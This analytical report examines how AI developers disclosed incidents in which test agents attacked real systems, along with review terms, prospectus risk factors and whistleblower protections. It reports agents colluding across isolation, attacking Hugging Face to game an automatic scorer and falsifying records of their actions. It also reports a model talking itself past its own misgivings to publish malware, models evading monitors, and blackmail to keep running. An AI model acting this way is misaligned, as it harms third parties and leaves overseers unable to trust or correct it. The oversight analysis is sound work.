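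Anthropic's description of the incidents deserves more scepticism than its dates. Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and contrasted them at some length with OpenAI's case. This has a fair basis, since OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to get out, while Claude faced no barrier and mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. But in all four runs that hit the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, and it never stopped for that reason. Another model, Mythos 5, wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious piece of software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reported all this itself, but its conclusion gives a milder impression than the details do.

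Disclosure was also easier for Anthropic than it had been for OpenAI. OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity, and customers who disliked Anthropic's news had no obviously safer company to switch to.

Naming Irregular may have made it harder for the contractor's other clients to stay silent. Willison's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that by 5 August OpenAI had published two further cases from tests run by outsiders, one involving Britain's AI Security Institute and one involving Irregular. In the Irregular case, as in one of Anthropic's, the made-up target shared its name with a real website. By 10 August, the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) had also named Meta, but this AI-generated summary does not say when Meta knew or whom it told. Dye's model of disclosure would predict roughly this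 pattern, because outsiders now had reason to think that Irregular's silent clients had something to report. Alternatively, Irregular may simply have warned all its clients at the same time.

Google's cases from May stayed out of the news until September, when a press report led the company to confirm them. Without knowing when Google found out about the cases, one can't say how much of the delay was concealment.

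### Incidents that nobody has reported

The table can include only incidents that became public. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. If most victims notice nothing, the public depends on developers to search their own records and disclose what they find. A company missing from the table, such as xAI, may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have found some and not disclosed them.

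The known cases are only a fraction of the total. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide that its agents did something unintended involving their systems, though some of these incidents may have been trivial. In Australia alone, the company has confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five government websites. It is still searching runs going back to November 2025, and in late September it put the cost at more than $500,000 a day. That is under half a per cent of its annualised revenue, but a company that preferred not to know about such incidents wouldn't spend the money. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none.

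Counting incidents is therefore a bad way to rank companies. OpenAI has the most rows in the table partly because its agents did the most damage, and partly because it searched hard and outsiders were watching it. If customers and legislators punish whoever reports the most, other companies will search less.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face case (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. The company gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts, including the models' written reasoning.

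They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

Wijk and colleagues give a more worrying account of the agents' motive than OpenAI does. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had tried to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of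 the transcripts contained some small falsification. Falsifying records is more serious than looking up answers, which spoils only one test, because it makes every later claim based on those records less reliable, including the developer's claims about safety. In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than a person.

OpenAI could strike out anything non-public from the review except the general scope and terms of the work. To its credit, it left in findings of this kind. But it had considerable control over the review. It chose the period, mostly 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier warning signs and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers had no mandate to judge how OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned repairs would work. They also changed some of their emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.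 They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that a genuinely independent investigation was impossible on these terms. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said more generally that groups like METR see only what a company lets them see, and need to keep its goodwill to be invited back. The findings about falsified records suggest that this dependence didn't make the reviewers timid about reporting what they saw, but it could still affect which questions they agree to leave out. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation should trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause, which could take weeks or months. This review, which spent six days on one week's events, fell well short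 of that.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also found gaps in OpenAI's 37-page report. The report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and has less technical detail than Hugging Face's account. It also omits the agents' messages, but this concealed little because OpenAI's staff had already shown some of them in public.

OpenAI says in its report that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. A 100-fold reduction would cut the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven. The risk to ordinary customers is probably much lower because they rarely set ChatGPT impossible hacking problems, but there are far more customers than test agents. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claim because its report was outside their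 remit. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both claims may be true, but so far readers have to rely on the companies' own statements.

### Grading one's own model

Readers have to take even more on trust in a system card, since there is no victim to contradict it. Sometimes companies release a model without a card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, although the company had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every major new model. That promise made the missing card conspicuous, but an omission inside a published card is much harder to spot.

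Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and as "low" for the later Opus 5.5. A company determined to reassure its customers would have kept the old wording, so the change counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. Without a probability attached, "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. That makes it difficult to say how much the risk rose, and readers can't later check whether the rating was right.

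Any such rating rests mostly on the absence of bad behaviour in tests and in records of the model at work, and both easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs amount to about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 test runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including a break-in, and a 95 per cent chance would have required some 70,000 runs. The break-ins also depended on a faulty test set-up, so the true rate elsewhere could be much lower or higher. Still, any rating that Anthropic gave before 24 July was based on records in which nobody had yet noticed that Claude was attacking real organisations.

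No one outside a company has the final say on how it rates its models. Anthropic has discussed with METR a review of its July incidents that would include access to all the transcripts. The review would test Anthropic's account of the break-ins, but not its judgement in reducing many different results to a one-word rating. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C− for their efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit* (2025). These grades cover each company's whole approach. To check a particular claim in a system card, someone would have to compare it with the test results and preferably repeat the tests.

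Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor them partly by searching this text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI reported that its tests of GPT-6 Astra had found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning reveals about potential misbehaviour. The company's disclosure of such an unwelcome finding about a flagship product suggests that it does not hide every weakness. OpenAI released the model anyway. Less than two weeks earlier, it had listed closer monitoring of written reasoning among its main remedies for the Hugging Face break-in.

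A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring is less likely to catch problems. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that monitoring would reveal it nine times out of ten. If nothing turns up, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If monitoring would reveal the tendency only half the time, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. A developer whose monitoring has weakened should therefore raise its rating of the risk, even if the new model has behaved exactly as well as the old one. Weaker monitoring would also make outside investigations harder, because Wijk and colleagues learned why the agents had attacked Hugging Face largely by reading what the agents wrote to themselves.

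## What Anthropic told investors

People who buy a company's shares can sue over its prospectus, but the company faces few legal consequences for rating its own model too favorably in a system card. Outsiders can therefore use Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, to compare what the company tells investors under threat of lawsuits with what it tells everyone else.

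### Why a prospectus lists risks

Risk factors are the part of a prospectus that lists what could harm the investment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them because a company knows far more about itself than buyers do, and could otherwise withhold bad news until they had invested. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company can be liable for material falsehoods and omissions, even if they were honest mistakes. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important.

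Securities law protects shareholders, not the public. A danger that falls entirely on outsiders matters in a prospectus only to the extent that it would hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. This is why Anthropic follows even its most serious warnings with remarks about harm to its business.

The law also encourages long lists of risks. If the shares fall because of a listed danger, buyers can hardly claim that the company hid it. Leaving out a warning may cost a company a great deal, and companies rarely get into legal trouble for sounding too gloomy. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

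A long list can make a serious danger harder to notice. Anthropic's risk factors run to more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, and would take an ordinary reader nearly five hours to read. Milgrom's buyer, who can take in only a few facts, would struggle with a list this long. The SEC requires a summary when the section exceeds 15 pages, and Anthropic's summary had 18 points, as NDTV Profit reports.

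Vague warnings don't always protect a company, however. It is safer if it admits what has already gone wrong. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for warning that security failures might happen when Google had already found a flaw that exposed users' data.

### How long the list was

Press reports give different page counts for the risk factors because they describe different versions of the filing. In September, Reuters saw a draft that Anthropic had not yet made public. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted about 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261, or 31 per cent. The public filing of 26 October had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. By mid-November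 the risk factors filled 97 pages.

SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June, used about 38 of 277 pages, or 14 per cent, to list its risks. It faces the same law and builds rockets as well as AI, so legal caution alone is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's list was more than twice as long. But Anthropic was also fighting the Department of War's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it discussed what would happen to its business if people came to regard its models as sentient. A page count doesn't separate these unusual problems from the danger of rogue systems, so the wording is more informative.

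### What the filing warns of

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It said it tries to reduce such risks, but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

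It also warned that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to "preserve the model's continued operation or access". The word "could" is rather mild, since a model had already worked out a blackmail plan in the test Hinton described. That test used an invented scenario, so "could" is defensible as a description of real use, but investors might have wanted to know whether the passage referred to future systems or to test results. IBTimes UK read it as describing advanced future systems, while NDTV Profit read it as reporting test results.

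Anthropic told investors that its models "have become better able to circumvent" systems designed to make them act as intended, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). It also said it had documented cases in which models "manipulate or subvert" monitoring, and it cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

In the draft, Anthropic called its models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission is useful to readers of its system cards, because the company bases ratings such as "low" and "very low" on the same tests.

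The company's warnings about self-improvement concern work it already does. Its models help develop their successors, and could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Progress could also move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the public filing that handing AI development to AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on one of the most dangerous steps it describes.

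Competition also affects how often Anthropic releases models. The company wrote in the draft that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his September essay on slowing down.

The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that Anthropic had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, less than the hundreds of billions it has promised to spend on computing. The draft didn't tell investors how much the company spent on safety, although Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

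The passage on insurance supports Shavell's point about damage that a company can't pay for. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". It disclosed this as a risk to its shareholders, but the risk is much greater for the people who would be left with losses that neither Anthropic nor its insurers could cover.

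### Mowshowitz's reading

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice while treating most alignment failures as ordinary engineering problems. He also thinks that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. This accusation is unusual, since critics more often suspect companies of exaggerating how much they care about safety, but Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic does make sacrifices. The day after the filing appeared, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credited the company with doing some things he appreciates "at substantial cost".

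He is partly right about the grammar. In one passage, Anthropic wrote that concerns about existential risk had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", an oddly distant way to describe a worry that its chief executive has expressed publicly for years. Anthropic was more direct in another passage, writing that sufficiently advanced systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", but only "if not developed and deployed responsibly". The condition makes it sound as if careful companies avoid the danger, an impression that Anthropic only partly corrects by admitting that its own efforts may fail.

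The accusation is easier to judge when the filing is compared with Amodei's public statements. Both entries on loss of control come from Boston 25 News. The filing's passage on jobs comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the listing-day promise comes from Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

| Subject | In the filing or its draft | Amodei in public |
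|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Autonomous misbehaviour "in extreme cases could even threaten humanity itself" |
| Loss of control | Systems could act "independently and at scale without human intervention" | In six months to a year, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet (September 2026) |
| Jobs | Disruption like that from earlier technologies, "but greater in magnitude" | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs (May 2025); "significant enduring job loss" is a decent possibility (June 2026) |
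| Pace | Frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent" to staying at the frontier | Anthropic will pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety (November 2026) |

The filing's language on extinction is about as strong as that of Amodei's essay on AI policy, quoted in the table, and stronger than what he said on television in September. When Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, a severe critic of the company, who was summarizing a longer interview. Still, Amodei evidently varies his tone between public occasions, so the filing can look timid or bold depending on which quotation it is compared with.

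The differences on loss of control and jobs are clearer. Amodei gave a date for the swarm, but the matching passage in the filing does not. In May 2025 he also put a number on job losses, whereas the filing says only that disruption could be larger than with earlier technologies. That comparison is reassuring because employment recovered from those technologies. But Amodei sees AI as a general substitute for human labour, which suggests that employment might not recover this time. The filing's passage on jobs omits this reason for worrying.

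But lawyers have an ordinary reason to avoid numbers. A forecast in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit if it proves wrong, and the protection that American law gives many corporate forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Lawyers would probably object to a figure such as "half of entry-level jobs" even if they believed it. Executives also know that their May 2025 forecast has drawn a lot of criticism. The missing numbers are therefore as consistent with caution as with downplaying.

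Anthropic's statements to investors and to the public differ most on pace. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to bring in outside evaluators, but not to slow down further unless the rest of the industry does too. On 19 November, the day after the company priced its shares, Amodei promised the public that it would take as long as safety required. These statements are compatible if Anthropic would delay a particular unsafe model but not slow its general progress, though Amodei still promised the public more than the filing promised investors.

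This supports Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic sounded less willing to make sacrifices when it spoke to investors, but it doesn't show which account is true. The company may be more cautious than it told investors, as he believes, or the filing may be accurate and Anthropic has oversold its caution to the public. Legal liability is a reason to give the filing more weight, though the best evidence will be what the company does when a finished model fails a test and a rival is about to release a better one.

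Some parts of the filing also count against him, because a company trying to hide its willingness to pay for safety would have disclosed as little of them as possible. Anthropic told investors that it had limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, potentially giving up near-term revenue. It also described a duty to balance shareholders' interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity". ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026) explains that the company's governance could lead it to choose strategies that don't make shareholders the most money.

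### A warning few companies have given

Wang and Soni note that the warning was unusual. Public companies routinely list the dangers of their products, they write, but "few, if any" have suggested that their technology could cause human extinction. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to fund a race towards greater AI autonomy while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

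The State of AI argues that a warning in a prospectus also means more than the same warning in an essay. It writes that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little to lose, and that doing so helped distinguish its brand, whereas risk factors are a legal statement of what management believes could go wrong. That is true, but companies mainly face liability for saying too little, so Anthropic has almost as much reason to include a danger it doesn't take seriously as one it does.

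Anthropic may have had little choice by then but to include the warning. Its chief executive had written about threats to humanity, and its safety researcher Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If the prospectus had left the subject out, a shareholder's lawyer could have quoted both men in court. Journalists also expected the warning. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilisation and raised the question of how lawyers would word the real one.

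The filing shows that Anthropic, to its credit, stood by its public warnings when it needed investors' money. It doesn't establish whether the company would have been as frank if nobody there had spoken up earlier. This suggests that letting employees speak has a practical benefit, because once they have described a danger in public, their employer takes a greater risk by leaving it out of a legal document.

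### How investors responded

By the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as the company was offering. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it and its founders sold 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

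Early share prices are a poor guide to what investors will eventually think. The financial company Truist studied 32 of the biggest share offerings ever and found that more than half of the stocks fell at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026).

In early October, weeks before the sale, prospective buyers still valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers, even though newspapers had already reported the draft's warnings about extinction and blackmail. Later that month, after the company briefed them on its finances, they lowered this to about $1.4–1.5 trillion. When technology shares fell on 5 November, the range dropped to $1.2–1.3 trillion, and some investors considered $1.1 trillion. The buyers were evidently more worried about finances and the stock market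 than about the risk factors.

Many buyers would not have needed to form an opinion on the danger. Index funds buy whatever enters the index they follow, and the research firm Intropic estimated these funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX thought some demand might come from investors who didn't want to miss a rare opportunity, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

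Investors who did think about the warning may not have believed it. They are used to prospectuses that list remote disasters, and a sceptic could have dismissed the passage on extinction as legal padding or as a boast about the product's power.

Others may have believed it and bought anyway. Suppose an investor expects $83 in Anthropic shares to grow to $200 in ten years, and $83 in an index fund to grow to $160, if humanity survives. A 10 per cent chance of extinction lowers the expected values to $180 and $144, because both investments are worthless if everyone dies. Anthropic is still the better buy by the same ratio. Mowshowitz makes this point about the company's shares and bonds, which he says would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone. The investor might be terrified of extinction and still buy, because refusing a few shares would do almost nothing to prevent it.

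Much the same applies to disasters that people survive. Shareholders can't lose more than they paid, so if a rogue system did $10 trillion of damage, someone who bought one share for $83 would lose at most $83. The share price therefore leaves out most of the harm to other people, the harm that matters most to the argument about externalities.

Some investors may also have taken the danger seriously but thought that Anthropic could manage it. They would consider accidents that might ruin the company but leave the rest of the economy intact. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the more immediate issue was what model misbehaviour meant for the companies' ability to grow. An investor who saw a 10 per cent chance of such an accident might pay about 10 per cent less for the shares. That discount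 would be hard to detect in a valuation that had moved between $2 trillion and $1.1 trillion within weeks for other reasons.

Strong demand is thus weak evidence of how dangerous investors think AI is, though it does weaken the idea that a company must keep quiet about catastrophe to raise money. But the incidents Anthropic mentioned had been in the news since July, and its rivals had reported similar ones. It is still unclear how investors would respond if the company's next filing disclosed a serious failure that outsiders had not heard of and no competitor shared.

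## Safeguards inside the companies: contracts, whistleblowing and boards

Employees often know about a failure long before investors or regulators do. An employee who wants to make it public has to consider how much pay she would lose, what her contract forbids and whether the law would protect her. Taking it to the board instead will help only if the directors have the power to act and no strong reason to ignore the problem.

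### Shares, vesting and silence

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest, meaning employees earn them in stages by staying. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in vested shares and will earn another $3 million over the next two years. If she publishes a warning that cuts the share price by 2 per cent and she keeps her job, she loses $160,000. If the company dismisses her, or she resigns to speak, she loses the whole $3 million, though her next employer may make up some of it. The threat to her job is therefore a much stronger reason to keep quiet than the threat to the share price.

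Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 per cent of the shares held by people with at least two years' service, with a cap of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. That offer included former staff, but a company could punish a critic by excluding her from such a sale.

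A stock-market listing removes this leverage, because shareholders no longer need the company to find them a buyer. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, until as late as mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. If noticeably more staff criticise the company after that date, it would suggest that their shares had kept them quiet, although a new incident in the same months could also explain the increase.

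Contracts can silence people more directly. A confidentiality agreement protects a company's information, so a former employee can still say what she thinks of facts that are already public. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even true criticism that reveals nothing secret.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign its non-disparagement agreement, had worked there on AI governance until April 2024.

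Vox published the terms that May. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. This was much harsher than the ordinary loss of unvested shares.

Sam Altman responded that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, signed by Altman and Jason Kwon. The documents make it harder to accept that the leadership could not have known, though the two may have signed without reading closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual.

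The agreements made former employees' silence almost worthless as evidence that nothing was wrong at OpenAI. They were also secret, so outsiders didn't know to discount that silence. But the agreements covered criticism on any subject, so they don't show that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger.

### What the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that companies held a great deal of information about risk but had only weak duties to share it. Seven people signed by name. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

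They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by taking away vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

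The fourth principle depends on the distinction between trade secrets and confidential information. Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, explains it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret is information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. Confidential information is anything non-public, including internal discussions. An email in which managers agree to ignore a failed test would be confidential, but it would not help a rival build the same model.

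OpenAI largely met the first principle with its reversal in May 2024. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce existing ones against people with safety concerns.

Both companies have met the second principle only in part. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises the right to report to government agencies, but the company arranges the hotline itself, whereas the signatories wanted an independent organisation. In October 2024 Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but this does not cover dangers that the policy allows. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise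 to pause, so carrying on in circumstances that would once have required a pause was no longer a breach.

The third principle is about culture, which is harder to check. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki. By contrast, a senior Anthropic researcher publicly contradicted any reassuring picture of his company in September 2026 (quoted below), but one outspoken researcher doesn't show that a junior colleague could do the same. Neither company's 2024 commitments went as far as the fourth principle, which would let staff take confidential evidence to the press as a last resort.

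Outsiders know less about Google, Meta and xAI. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A worried employee can't ask an outside lawyer or journalist to compare an unpublished policy with a rival's, and the public can't hold the company to it, though the policy may still protect people well.

### Dangers that break no law

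Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. An engineer who reports that her employer is dumping toxic waste is protected from retaliation because dumping is illegal. If she reports that a new model often evades its monitors, she may not be protected, because releasing the model may be legal. Hilton and colleagues made this point about risks that governments had not yet regulated.

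Anthropic's listing has narrowed the gap a little. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that a model was under control while its own tests showed otherwise, an employee could now report the false statement with that protection, even if the danger was lawful. The employee would have to reasonably believe that the company had misled investors, and that would be hard to argue because the prospectus contains 97 pages of warnings.

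California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers dangers even when no law has been broken. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This can include the risk from a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. In effect, the law imposes part of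 the second principle on Google, Meta and xAI as well.

The law's protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who trains models and notices a problem by chance may not qualify. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press. The law also doesn't count job losses as a catastrophic risk, so it would not have helped Tom Cunningham's former colleagues if OpenAI had shelved a sound study of unemployment.

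The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would protect people who report lawbreaking or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker fired for such a report could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026).

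In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI staff from taking concerns to the federal government. The office lists 22 groups that support the bill. In June 2026, more than a year after its introduction, the bill was still in its first committee. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

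### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

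Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a particular failure. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the race to force it to cut corners. He thought its safety work was sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing the Wall Street Journal. But he had come to believe that no company could safely build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

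Coxon also wrote that the executives who soften their language for the press admit in private that they are afraid, according to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report in Yeniçağ that reproduces his post. He heard such remarks more recently than Geoffrey Hinton could have.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and felt they had to build the technology themselves. His account of OpenAI suggests that people there sincerely underestimated the stakes rather than deceiving others about them.

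Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns OpenAI equity, however, so he isn't financially neutral about the industry. He could profit if alarm makes investors think AI is more valuable, as some critics believe, or lose money if it leads to strict regulation. Any such profit is uncertain, whereas his loss from leaving Anthropic was definite, and he criticised a company whose shares he owns.

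Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), but two of its current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the company's present course would not clearly lead to one. Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down, which may or may not have been related to the resignation.

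Hubinger's reply is in some ways better evidence than the resignation. He still had a job and colleagues to lose, and he was describing the state of work he led. His reply is also a counterexample to the idea that Anthropic's staff can't speak frankly, at least if they are senior and their chief executive has said similar things.

### Who speaks up and who doesn't

People who resign in public are not a random sample of those who know about the risks, so the number of resignations alone doesn't show how many employees are worried. Suppose 1,000 employees understand the risks. If 100 are gravely worried and one in 20 of those resigns publicly, outsiders hear five warnings. They would also hear five if 500 were gravely worried and one in 100 of those resigned publicly.

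Pay probably also affects which worried employees speak out. Coxon left before he had earned any Anthropic shares. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their stock. Employees with large unvested holdings have more to lose than either group, and some of them will know more about current models than a newcomer or a former colleague.

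Employees who stay are no more representative than those who leave. Some stay because they think the danger is small, others because they believe they can reduce it from inside, and others for the money. An outside body could learn more from an anonymous survey of the whole technical staff than from either group's public statements, if the company couldn't choose who took part or see individual answers.

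### Anthropic's trust and its founders

An employee who prefers to stay can try to convince the board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's investors, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's five members as "financially disinterested." The trust's special share carries no right to profits.

The trust itself can't cancel a release or dismiss Amodei. It acts through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees learned on Monday that a model due out on Thursday could evade its monitors, they could ask their four directors to step in, and replace them if they refused. The new directors would then have to overrule Amodei before Thursday. The trustees could manage this only if they had replacements ready, although the threat of replacement alone might persuade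 the existing directors. The trustees would also need to hear about the problem, and most of their information has to come from the company.

If a public statement such as a system card understated a risk, the trustees could not correct it themselves and would again have to work through directors. They would also have less reason to act quickly than with a dangerous release, even though readers might rely on the mistaken rating for months.

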